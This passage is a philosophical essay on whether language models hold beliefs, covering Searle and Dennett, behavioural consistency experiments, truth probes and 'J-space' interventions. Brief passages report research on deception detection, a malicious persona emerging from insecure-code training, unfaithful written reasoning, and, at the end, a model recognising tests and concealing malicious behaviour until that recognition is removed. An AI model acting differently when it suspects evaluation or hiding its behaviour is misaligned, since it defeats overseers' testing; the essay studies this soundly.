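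Language models learn to talk by copying human writing, which weakens any argument that takes a model's conversation as evidence of some further state behind it. This doesn't refute Dennett, who wasn't inferring a further state and can say that the pattern of behavior counts as belief however it arose. Children also learn to talk by copying adults, although they learn by moving about and handling things as well.

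A stronger defence combines Searle's first-person argument with an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They imagine a language called English*, which has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. The texts its speakers write are statistically just like ours. The argument could then run:

1. A model trained on English* texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English texts, and would give the same outputs.
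2. So nothing inside the model settles whether its words have their English meanings or their English* meanings.
3. A person who speaks English knows that she means what the words mean in English.
4. So there is something in her that settles what she means, and the model lacks it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example only to deny that a model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Extended in this way, the example becomes a stronger version of Searle's objection, because it applies even if the model behaves perfectly and is arbitrarily complex inside, and it doesn't require imagining being locked in a room with a rulebook.

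The argument's strength depends on what the words of English* mean. Suppose "rabbit" means carburettor in English*. A child who grew up among English* speakers would hear the word around engines, and her brain would develop differently from an English-speaking child's. A model trained only on text would miss this difference, but many current models also learn from images, and engineers could connect a model to cameras and robotic arms. This version of the argument shows a limitation of systems that learn only from text, but it doesn't apply to every possible language model.

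If "rabbit" in English* instead meant undetached rabbit part, with Quine's compensating changes to other words, cameras would no longer help the model. The child's eyes and ears wouldn't help her either, and her brain would presumably develop the same way in both communities. Searle would again need the doubtful assumption that her conscious thoughts determine which of the two she means.

The second step also doesn't rule out that something outside the model determines what its words mean. A photocopier would make the same marks from an English book as from its English* counterpart, yet each copy would have the meaning of its original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies usually preserve meaning, so a machine's output can be meaningful even if the machine is insensitive to the difference between the two languages. A defender of Searle could accept this for words on a page but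 deny it for a thinker's own thoughts.

Searle claims that the brain has causal powers which no program can provide. Schwitzgebel mentions one version of this claim, in which consciousness requires intricate biological processes that silicon chips could never reproduce. Evidence that a computer had the same causal powers as the brain could change Searle's answer, but better performance in conversation or the discovery of more elaborate representations in a model's activations could not.

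## Experiments on whether models act as if they hold beliefs

If interpretationism is right, experiments on behaviour can help to show whether language models have beliefs. Researchers can test whether treating a model as a believer predicts what it does in many different situations. Earlier tests mostly asked models questions and looked for contradictions in the answers. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found that models could answer consistently in the areas it covered, but left open whether answering questions is enough to show belief. Beliefs also guide action, so more recent experiments compare what models report with what they choose.

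### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same uncertain fact. The number stands for the model's degree of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). They took the idea of testing belief by prediction from interpretationism, but didn't assume that the theory is correct.

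The experiments used three kinds of case, with 500 cases of each kind. In the first, the model reads about a patient from an American health survey who may have chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which most of the players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and considers whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and considers which of two conditions gave the higher average result. Each model answered 16 questions about every case.

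Three of the questions about a patient ask how likely it is that the patient has the disease. The model gives a number, picks a phrase such as "somewhat likely", and picks one of five ranges. The other 13 questions ask for a decision. One simply asks whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 state the conditions in one of three ways:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3, 20, 10 or 5 per cent.
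- Assume that missing a sick patient is 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as costly as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise.

These are the same four choices in different words. If r is the cost ratio or the gain from the bet, an agent that wants the best average result should act whenever its degree of belief is above 1/(r + 1). Suppose its degree of belief that a patient is ill is 0.15. When r is 9, the bet gains 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.50 points on average, so the agent should accept it. Leaving the patient unscreened has an expected cost of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, while screening has an expected cost of 0.85, so it should also screen. The same calculation for each value of r gives:

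| r | Threshold | Average gain from the bet | Expected cost of not screening | Expected cost of screening | Consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 | Decline |
| 4 | 20% | −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 | Decline |
| 9 | 10% | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.85 | Act |
| 19 | 5% | 2.00 | 2.85 | 0.85 | Act |

There are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to answer 12 yes-or-no questions. A perfectly consistent agent could give only five of these sets of answers, because its answers depend only on how many of the four thresholds its degree of belief reaches. If a model's answers come close to one of the five, its degree of belief is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, since one number summarizes 12 answers.

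### The statistical model and its results

Smolin and Wilder didn't require perfect consistency. They wrote z for the model's degree of belief, and assumed that its chance of acting depends on z like this:

> logit Pr(act) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The researchers estimated α and β separately for each question from the model's answers about one set of cases, then tested the resulting predictions on another set. Together, α and β determine the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to act or decline, and β determines how sharply its behaviour changes around that point.

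Suppose a model follows its instructions on average, so that it is equally likely to act or decline when z equals the threshold. For the patient whose z is 0.15, a model with a β of 1 will act 61 per cent of the time when the threshold is 10 per cent and 41 per cent of the time when it is 20 per cent, so we can infer little about z from its choices. If β is 10, the figures are 99 per cent and 3 per cent, and the model's choices match the table almost exactly. The weaker models in the study were more like the model with a β of 1, and the stronger ones were more like the model with a β of 10.

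The assumption that β is positive matters because a single number could in principle encode any behaviour if we were free to choose how to decode it, just as a catalogue number can stand for a whole book. A positive β makes the chance of acting rise with z, so the number works like a degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number and allowing more flexible curves, but neither improved the predictions.

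For each new case, they estimated z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, estimating z from the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood. The nine models tested were Gemma 3 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. One measure of success was how often the predictions correctly ordered pairs of cases in which the model answered differently. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models did much worse.

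A harder test is more relevant to Dennett, who required that attributing beliefs yield predictions we did not already have. The researchers fitted their equation to answers from two of the three ways of wording the choice, such as thresholds and costs, and used it to predict answers to the third. They also fitted it to two of the three kinds of case and predicted answers to the third. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate, accounting for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For the weaker models, they became significantly less accurate.

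Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent choices, often needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent threshold. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these inconsistent models have degrees of belief, because their choices still vary systematically with z. An interpretationist who has accepted Stich's point about mistakes can agree. A man who dislikes gambling may turn down a good bet, but we can still learn what he thinks is likely from which bets he turns down.

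A simple risk calculator creates a problem for this way of testing belief. A spreadsheet could calculate the probability of kidney disease from a patient's age, weight and medical history and compare it with whatever threshold we enter. It would pass the medical part of the experiment perfectly, yet hardly anyone would say it believed the patient was ill. An interpretationist can answer that the spreadsheet is predictable only over a tiny range of behaviour and could not handle a game of Werewolf. That is a good answer, but it also means the experiment supports attributing beliefs to language models only within the range of behaviour it tests. Every case involves a single decision about a yes-or-no question, and Smolin and Wilder say researchers should go on to other kinds of task.

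The prompts also required the models to give their reasoning before answering. A model could therefore write that the patient had about a 15 per cent chance of being ill and then compare this figure with the threshold. People make careful decisions in the same way, so this doesn't make the coherence an illusion. But the models might be less coherent when they act without first working out a probability.

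### Models that bet against their own predictions

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement between what models report and what they do. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. In one experiment, they measured how confident each model was about a future event, then showed it the odds on a prediction market and asked it to bet up to $100 in line with its beliefs. Given its own confidence, no model bet on the right side more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not.

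The stronger models could clearly follow the task, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly when the event was a fair coin toss. They may have used a bad strategy when the answer was less obvious. Someone who thinks an event is 60 per cent likely should bet against it if the market puts it at 80 per cent, because the price is too high. A bettor who just backs the more likely outcome will get this wrong even if she has a definite belief. Or the odds may have changed what the models believed. An agent that trusted the market completely would see no advantage in betting on either side.

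Each model also tended to bet on the same side when the researchers gave it a different goal for its winnings, with a correlation of about 90 per cent. So something stable was guiding the bets, but it wasn't the confidence the researchers had measured.

In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. They should have searched more often when they were less confident, but for most models the link between confidence and searching was only moderate. When the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong, its willingness to change the answer was also only moderately related to its confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty, but kept answering when the penalties for mistakes made it better to abstain.

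Pal and colleagues offer two explanations, and suspect that both are partly right. Their ways of measuring confidence may miss what the models rely on, or the models may have no fixed confidence that guides all their actions. The second explanation would be a problem for attributing precise degrees of belief to these models, but less of a problem for attributing ordinary beliefs, because a man can believe that his sister lives in Leeds without having exact odds at which he would bet on it.

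### When decisions reveal more than reports

Wilder had earlier helped develop a way to check whether a model acts on the probabilities it reports. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied it to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models estimated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

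Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it only in the first group. If more people in the first group turn out to have the disease, the model's decisions must have reflected information that was missing from its reported probabilities. All four models showed this discrepancy to some degree in all four medical tasks, though it was usually small for the stronger models. For these models, knowing the decisions as well as the reported probabilities reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 or 6 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent for Llama.

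This is a reason not to identify a model's belief with the number it reports. But it doesn't suggest that the model has no belief, since its decisions were better informed than its reports. Similarly, an experienced doctor may order the right test for a patient without being able to put a number on the risk.

A second check was whether the models' choices changed in the right direction as their reported probabilities rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In 6, the result was compatible with no change, and in one, Llama on children with fever, the choices changed in the wrong direction.

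### Breaking the rules of probability

Even if a model acts on its reported probabilities, those probabilities may be inconsistent with each other. If half of a group of patients smoke, and the risk of a disease is 30 per cent for smokers and 10 per cent for the others, the risk for the whole group must be 20 per cent. Yamin and colleagues found that models often broke this rule by a wide margin, and that the models that acted most consistently on their reports weren't reliably better at following it.

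*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence in a model's probabilities by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a model gives a party a 60 per cent chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 50 per cent chance of not winning. If it bought bets on both outcomes at those prices, it would pay $1.10 and always get back exactly $1. The paper reports strong evidence of incoherence when models were asked about events one at a time. The size of the errors changed with the wording of the prompt, and averaging several answers reduced them only modestly.

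Other research looks at how models respond to evidence. Bayes' theorem specifies how much new evidence should change a degree of belief. If a patient has a 10 per cent chance of being ill, and a positive test is six times as likely in someone who is ill as in someone who is not, a positive result raises the odds of illness from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40 per cent. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways models can take in evidence. Some gave nearly the result that Bayes' theorem requires, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

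Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often led to better performance. If a model's own figures imply 40 per cent but it moves to 60, and 60 is more accurate, then something was wrong with the figures it started from. Chen and colleagues conclude that this is true of the models' probabilities in general. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues similarly found that models in biased-coin experiments broadly updated as they should, and went wrong mainly because they began with poor estimates.

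We shouldn't expect any believer to follow these rules exactly. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) required a model's estimated probabilities to satisfy four inequalities with almost no tolerance for error, and no model passed in more than 0.206 per cent of cases in any subject area. People would presumably fail such a strict test too. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave models a task that psychologists had already given to people, which involved guessing whether someone is a doctor or a nurse. People and models both used the evidence in roughly the right way but departed somewhat from what their own earlier estimates implied.

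### Whether the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers tested. Smolin and Wilder tested none of the same models as Pal and colleagues, whose strongest models were older. They also estimated a belief from many answers, while Pal and colleagues compared one measure of confidence with one kind of action. A model can break the rules of probability and still be highly predictable when we treat it as a believer, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high can still be used to predict whether a pond will freeze.

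Researchers disagree about whether more capable models are more coherent. Smolin and Wilder found that they generally were, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions. Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models, but that models that did better on a task still tended to act more consistently on it, with an average correlation of 0.51. Their study covered only seven models, so it is weak evidence either way. Giving the betting task to the newer models would be a better test than comparing the existing figures.

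On present evidence, attributing degrees of belief to the strongest models predicts their choices in simple decisions, but works poorly for the weakest. This is roughly what an interpretationist who thinks having beliefs is a matter of degree should expect.

### Whose beliefs they are

A company may use the same model weights in thousands of conversations at once, and what one user types normally has no effect on the others. If you tell a chatbot that your train is late, it will act as if it believes you only in that conversation. So "the model" may not be a single believer, although the discussion so far has made it sound like one.

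In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several things that might have the belief. The model itself, meaning its design and weights, is a poor candidate because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, because computers in New York may process one part of a conversation and computers in Texas the next, while each chip also works on other people's conversations. Beckmann and Butlin think a stronger candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the calculations take place. Chalmers prefers the whole thread of the conversation, because a company may switch to a different model halfway through.

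Interpretationists can decide what holds a belief by looking for the thing whose behaviour is predicted well by a simple and coherent set of beliefs, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. By this standard, the belief about your train belongs to one conversation. The belief that Paris is the capital of France would help to predict almost all conversations, because it comes from the weights they share.

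Smolin and Wilder tested how much a conversation affects the probability a model gives. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without asking for a final probability. The reasoning varied because the models choose tokens partly at random. One response might focus on a patient's age, for example, and another on his normal blood pressure. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time.

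About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. The researchers could also predict a model's choices better from other answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning, though the latter usually helped too. So conversations with the same model tend to start from similar beliefs, which can then diverge as the model reasons. The other half of the variation remained even when the reasoning was identical, which suggests that a single conversation doesn't always have an exact degree of belief either.

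The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a language model lasts long enough to hold beliefs. The model makes a separate pass for every token, and he thinks successive passes have too little in common because only the transcript and the weights connect them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction after token 101 draws on 64,000 separate streams of this information.

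That is a lot of information, but a program that deleted the intermediate results could recalculate them from the transcript and the weights. Birch could therefore say that they add nothing to the connection he has already described. Interpretationists needn't settle this, because they only require that one set of beliefs make sense of the whole conversation.

### Role-play

A single conversation can also seem to contain two believers. If you ask a chatbot to play someone who thinks the Earth is flat, you can predict its next twenty replies by supposing it believes this. If you then ask it to drop the role and plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago, you will predict its replies better by supposing it believes the Earth is round.

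Models learn from text by people who disagree with one another. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a small network trained on 10,000 short documents by imaginary authors with conflicting beliefs. The documents it generated contradicted one another, but it could keep to a single author's views within a document.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training brings out and refines one of the many characters a model has learned to simulate, the Assistant. They think users are in effect talking to something like a character in a story. Beckmann and Butlin accordingly consider whether a persona could be the believer, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. Personas can be surprisingly stable. For example, training a model to write insecure code can give it a broadly malicious character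 that also appears in conversations about other subjects.

Being able to predict behaviour by attributing beliefs is not always enough to show that anyone holds them. We can predict what a novelist will make a jealous husband say by attributing suspicions to him, even though he doesn't exist. An interpretationist can explain this by pointing to the novelist's other behaviour, which shows that she is making him up. Similarly, a model playing a flat-Earther stops expressing his opinions as soon as the role-play ends. If nothing we did could make a model stop expressing the Assistant's opinions, an interpretationist would have no reason to regard them as a pretence.

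### Lying or changing one's mind

The same uncertainty affects attempts to catch models lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that testing a lie detector requires known examples of lies, and that identifying a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Many supposed examples come from prompts that put the model in a fictional situation, where it is often unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or just playing a deceptive character as instructed.

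Smith and colleagues also found that prompts sometimes appear to change what a model believes. Suppose a manufacturer's instructions say that a drug has no side effects, and a model that has read them tells customers the same. In another conversation, without those instructions, it lists several side effects. The instructions may have convinced the model, in which case it was honest both times, even though it looks as if it lied to the customers.

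One way to find out would be to give the model a different task in the first conversation, such as estimating how much money the manufacturer should set aside for compensation, and see whether it still assumes that the drug is harmless. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the circumstances in this way to see how the model's actions depend on what it seems to believe. They expect attributing beliefs to remain difficult, especially in simple conversations, where a model can do little except talk.

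A belief that a prompt creates in a model may disappear when the conversation ends. By contrast, a woman who is told on Monday that a drug is safe, and accepts it, will usually still think so on Tuesday, so knowing her belief helps us predict what she will do all week. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats consistency within one conversation as a weaker requirement than consistency across separate ones. If a model meets only the weaker requirement, an interpretationist can still attribute beliefs to each conversation, but has less reason to attribute them to the model as a whole.

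### What Searle could accept

Searle could accept all these results and still say that the models believe nothing. He could agree that assigning a model a degree of belief of 0.15 correctly predicts that it will decline a bet at 4 to 1 and accept it at 9 to 1, just as he would use a thermostat's setting to predict when the heating will come on without thinking that the thermostat has beliefs. For him, the experiments measure how well we can describe the models as if they had beliefs. In Chalmers's terms, the results are evidence of quasi-belief.

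Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept their findings but deny that the findings are evidence of belief. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both of their checks, its observed choices are the same as those of some roughly rational agent that really holds the reported beliefs. But they compare passing to "failing to falsify" the model's report, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

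The results make it harder to deny that language models have beliefs without relying on an argument like Searle's. A critic who says the models contradict themselves too much to have beliefs now has to explain why one number predicts so many of the strongest models' choices.

Experiments on behaviour also can't rule out a machine like Blockhead. Smolin and Wilder asked each model for 500 × 3 × 16 = 24,000 answers, and an ordinary computer file could store that many answers copied from a consistent agent. Nobody thinks the models work like this, but our reasons come from what we know about their size and training. If belief requires the right internal organisation, it matters whether one state inside the model affects all 16 answers about a patient or 16 separate processes happen to agree.

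## Evidence from inside language models

Researchers can look inside a language model for a single state that affects many of its answers. They can record every activation, change some of them and run the model again from the same starting point, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. Block worried that sensible behaviour might come from processing too simple to count as thought, and researchers can now examine a model's processing. Searle denied that any processing could give a program's symbols meaning, so it is less clear what finding would change his mind.

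### Probes and interventions

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced probes in 2016. To build one that detects truth, researchers collect sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" and label each as true or false. They run every sentence through the model and record the activations, which are the numbers that one layer produces for the last token. The probe is trained only on these numbers and the labels. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the sentence as true if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until most classifications match the labels, and researchers then test the probe on new sentences. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the total measures how far along that direction a sentence's activations lie.

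A probe that passes the test has found something that correlates with truth in those sentences, but it may not be truth itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained in 2023 on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Even with negations included, a probe might detect whether a sentence is both true and easy to check online, or whether most Westerners believe it, rather than whether it is true.

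Even a probe that detected truth wouldn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model was never given the rules or a picture of the board, but a probe could read from its activations which squares held black and white pieces. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe read a different piece on one square, the model's next moves were legal on the altered board.

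Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler probe worked if it classified pieces as "my piece" or "your piece" instead of "black" or "white". In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) thinks such discoveries can narrow down what an internal state represents. This resembles Dennett's preference for the interpretation with the shorter description. Nanda's finding doesn't refute Quine, because someone could still translate "my piece" as "black piece on black's turn or white piece on white's turn", but it gives us a reason to prefer one translation.

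### Requirements for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a model internally labels sentences as true or false and uses those labels in producing text. They propose four requirements that a state can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. To see how these work, we can apply them to a truth direction that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023. They found it with a simple probe, which subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

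Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about subjects on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. Attributing beliefs to a model would have little point if they didn't help explain its success. Marks and Tegmark's direction did well on accuracy, since it separated true from false statements about simple facts.

Coherence requires the state to mark related sentences consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same way as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The result was weaker on this requirement, because the direction that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements contained negations.

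The uniformity requirement is that the same method of reading the state must work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Otherwise, researchers couldn't use it to find out what a model believes about anything they hadn't already tested. Marks and Tegmark considered whether models might represent the truth of various kinds of statement without having a single feature for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity.

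Use requires the state to guide what the model writes, as a belief would. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and changed its activations along the direction they had identified. This changed the probabilities the model gave to the answers "True" and "False", so the model was using the information, at least to label sentences. But beliefs guide much more than how we label sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If shifting its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false made it recommend the newspaper, that would be better evidence of belief.

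Later research has clarified the problem with negation. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) report that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found two truth-related directions, one that works for statements in general and one that depends on whether a statement contains a negation. A simplified calculation shows how this could mislead a probe. Call the general direction g and the other one p, and suppose they are perpendicular and equally long. True statements without negations differ from false ones by g + p, and true statements with negations differ from false ones by g − p. A probe trained only on the first kind will measure how far each activation lies along g + p. For statements with negations, the difference it detects between true and false is:

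> (g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|² = 0

The probe then does no better than chance. If its training included both kinds equally, the effects of p would cancel and the probe would find g. This probably does not fully explain Azaria and Mitchell's results, because their probes still did badly after some training on other sentences with negations.

In 2025, Bao and colleagues tested whether truth directions still track truth under logical transformations and in question answering. Friedman and Duede cite this work as evidence that researchers can overcome many of the earlier problems, and think the results for sufficiently large models suggest that these directions are accurate and uniform. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is unclear whether the evidence shows that models use them. Researchers still don't agree that any model has a single internal mark of truth that fully plays the role of belief.

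### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues took a different approach, looking for states that a model is ready to put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they studied several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how changing the activations at one layer would affect what the model goes on to write. For each layer, they calculated:

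> J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Here h(layer) is the list of numbers for a token at that layer, and h(final) is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much each number in the second list would change with a slight change to a number in the first. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects specific to one text. Combining J with the model's last step, which turns its final numbers into scores for tokens, gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later.

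At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active. The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that such a small set can describe. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, but it has a disproportionate effect on the model's reasoning.

For example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens finds it at intermediate layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. An activation with five units of "spider" and one of "ant" would become one with one unit of "spider" and five of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6.

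Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 questions that required an unspoken step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than exchanging the answers. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to work out the number of legs, and that the exchange did not work merely because the "spider" direction contains some "8".

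The researchers also tested whether the rest of the activations could have the same effect. For 90 questions, they found the pattern for the unspoken step by another method and divided it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variation, but exchanging it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Exchanging the remainder did so in 28 per cent. That figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant part of the J-space fixed.

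Much of what the model does seems not to depend on the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could identify the language, name a famous author who wrote in that language and continue the passage. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reports that models with the J-space blocked could still interact normally but lost their higher-order cognitive functions.

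The altered model is hard to interpret. Its answers suggest that it believes the passage is in French, but it continues the passage in Spanish, which suggests otherwise. People can show a similar division when they follow a pronunciation rule that they would describe wrongly if asked. An interpretationist can say that the model uses different information for its answers than for its grammar, and that "it believes the passage is in French" describes only part of what it does. So even when researchers find an internal state with clear effects, that state may lack some of the features we normally expect of a belief.

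### Beliefs implanted by training

Another way to study a belief is to try to create one. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) discusses a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the language model GPT-J. The model normally completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers first corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer. They then restored the original activations one location at a time and found that those in a middle layer were most important for recovering it. Finally, they trained that layer further until the model tended to answer "Rome".

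The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. An interpretationist would hope to find this, because a belief should affect more than the sentence used to create it. But the model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", and edits of this kind involving "cheese" don't seem to carry over to "fromage". The edit produced some of the behavior we would expect from someone who thought the tower was in Rome, but not enough to make that belief the best interpretation of the model.

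Gurnee and colleagues used further training to implant ethical principles instead of a fact. They trained a model to state the principles if someone interrupted it in certain situations and asked it to reflect. They didn't train it to behave differently when nobody interrupted, but its behaviour improved in those cases too. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. So the training had created internal states that guided what the model did, as well as what it said about its principles. However, a principle is more like a goal than a belief about how things are, so this doesn't show that the same method could make a model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

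### Whether language models resemble lookup tables

Language models are too small to store a reply for every possible conversation, but they might still work like Blockhead on a smaller scale, with a separate stored response for each kind of question. Changing one entry in Blockhead's table would change only one reply. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model works this way by swapping its direction for "France" with its direction for "China" in different questions. The same swap made the model give China's capital, language and continent instead of France's.

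They made 192 such exchanges, involving countries, months, animals and numbers. The expected answer became the model's first choice in 76 cases (40 per cent), and in 101 (53 per cent) when they doubled the strength of the change. Exchanges failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The exchanges worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens does not pick out the right directions for them.

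Several kinds of question about a country use the same representation of it, which matters more than whether the model looks up capitals in one table and languages in another. A critic could say that it does, and may be right, but people also memorise capitals. Two hundred countries and ten kinds of question would require only 2,000 stored facts, which the model could use in any number of conversations. Blockhead would need a separate entry for every way of asking about each fact.

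When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens found 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, and interventions confirmed that the model used these results in that order. A machine that had stored the answer to the whole calculation would not need to work out 21 or 42 first.

Looking inside a model can also reveal a cruder method than its behaviour suggests. Grzankowski describes a study of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In one example, John and Mary go shopping, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to end the sentence with the name of the person who gets it. The model answers "Mary", as we would expect if it understood that people don't usually give things to themselves. But researchers found that it identified the names, ruled out any that appeared more than once and wrote the one that was left. Grzankowski thinks this is more like mechanical pattern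 matching than linguistic competence. Behaviour could also reveal the method, because a program that used only this rule would have no name left to write if the sentence had also mentioned Mary twice.

These findings considerably weaken the comparison with Blockhead. Block objected to a machine that merely found stored strings, whereas Claude combines a small number of representations in many different ways. The findings don't show that language models meet every standard Block might set for intelligence. The interventions also help to answer the complaint that patterns in behaviour can't explain actions. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the state that the lens detected changed the model's answer, so that state was one of the causes of the answer.

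### From concepts to beliefs

However, having the concept of a spider is different from believing something about spiders, so Chalmers distinguishes finding a system's concepts from finding its attitudes to whole propositions. He calls the latter propositional interpretability. His long-term aim is a "thought log" of a system's important beliefs, goals and degrees of belief as they change. For a chess program, an entry might record that the program wants to win, thinks moving its queen to a certain square gives it an 80 per cent chance of doing so, and has therefore decided to make that move.

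The project resembles Lewis's attempt to work out what Karl believes from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has that much information about a person's brain, but engineers can know almost everything about the calculations a language model performs. They still need a theory of which beliefs those calculations amount to. Chalmers thinks such a theory will probably have to consider both the causes and the effects of an internal state. Probes mostly investigate the causes, and interventions mostly investigate the effects.

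Existing methods can produce only fragments of a thought log. To train a typical truth probe, researchers must choose the proposition in advance and know whether it is true in each training example. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 with one probe for names, another for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Researchers can use the three together to infer from a model's activations that, for example, it represents Greg as living in Italy. A model's written reasoning is already in whole sentences, but it often misstates why the model reached its answer.

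The Jacobian lens has the same limitation, since it mostly produces lists of single words. During some safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space, which they interpret as the model recognising that it was being tested. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. But we can't tell from the words alone whether the model believed that the situation was fake, suspected it or was only considering the possibility.

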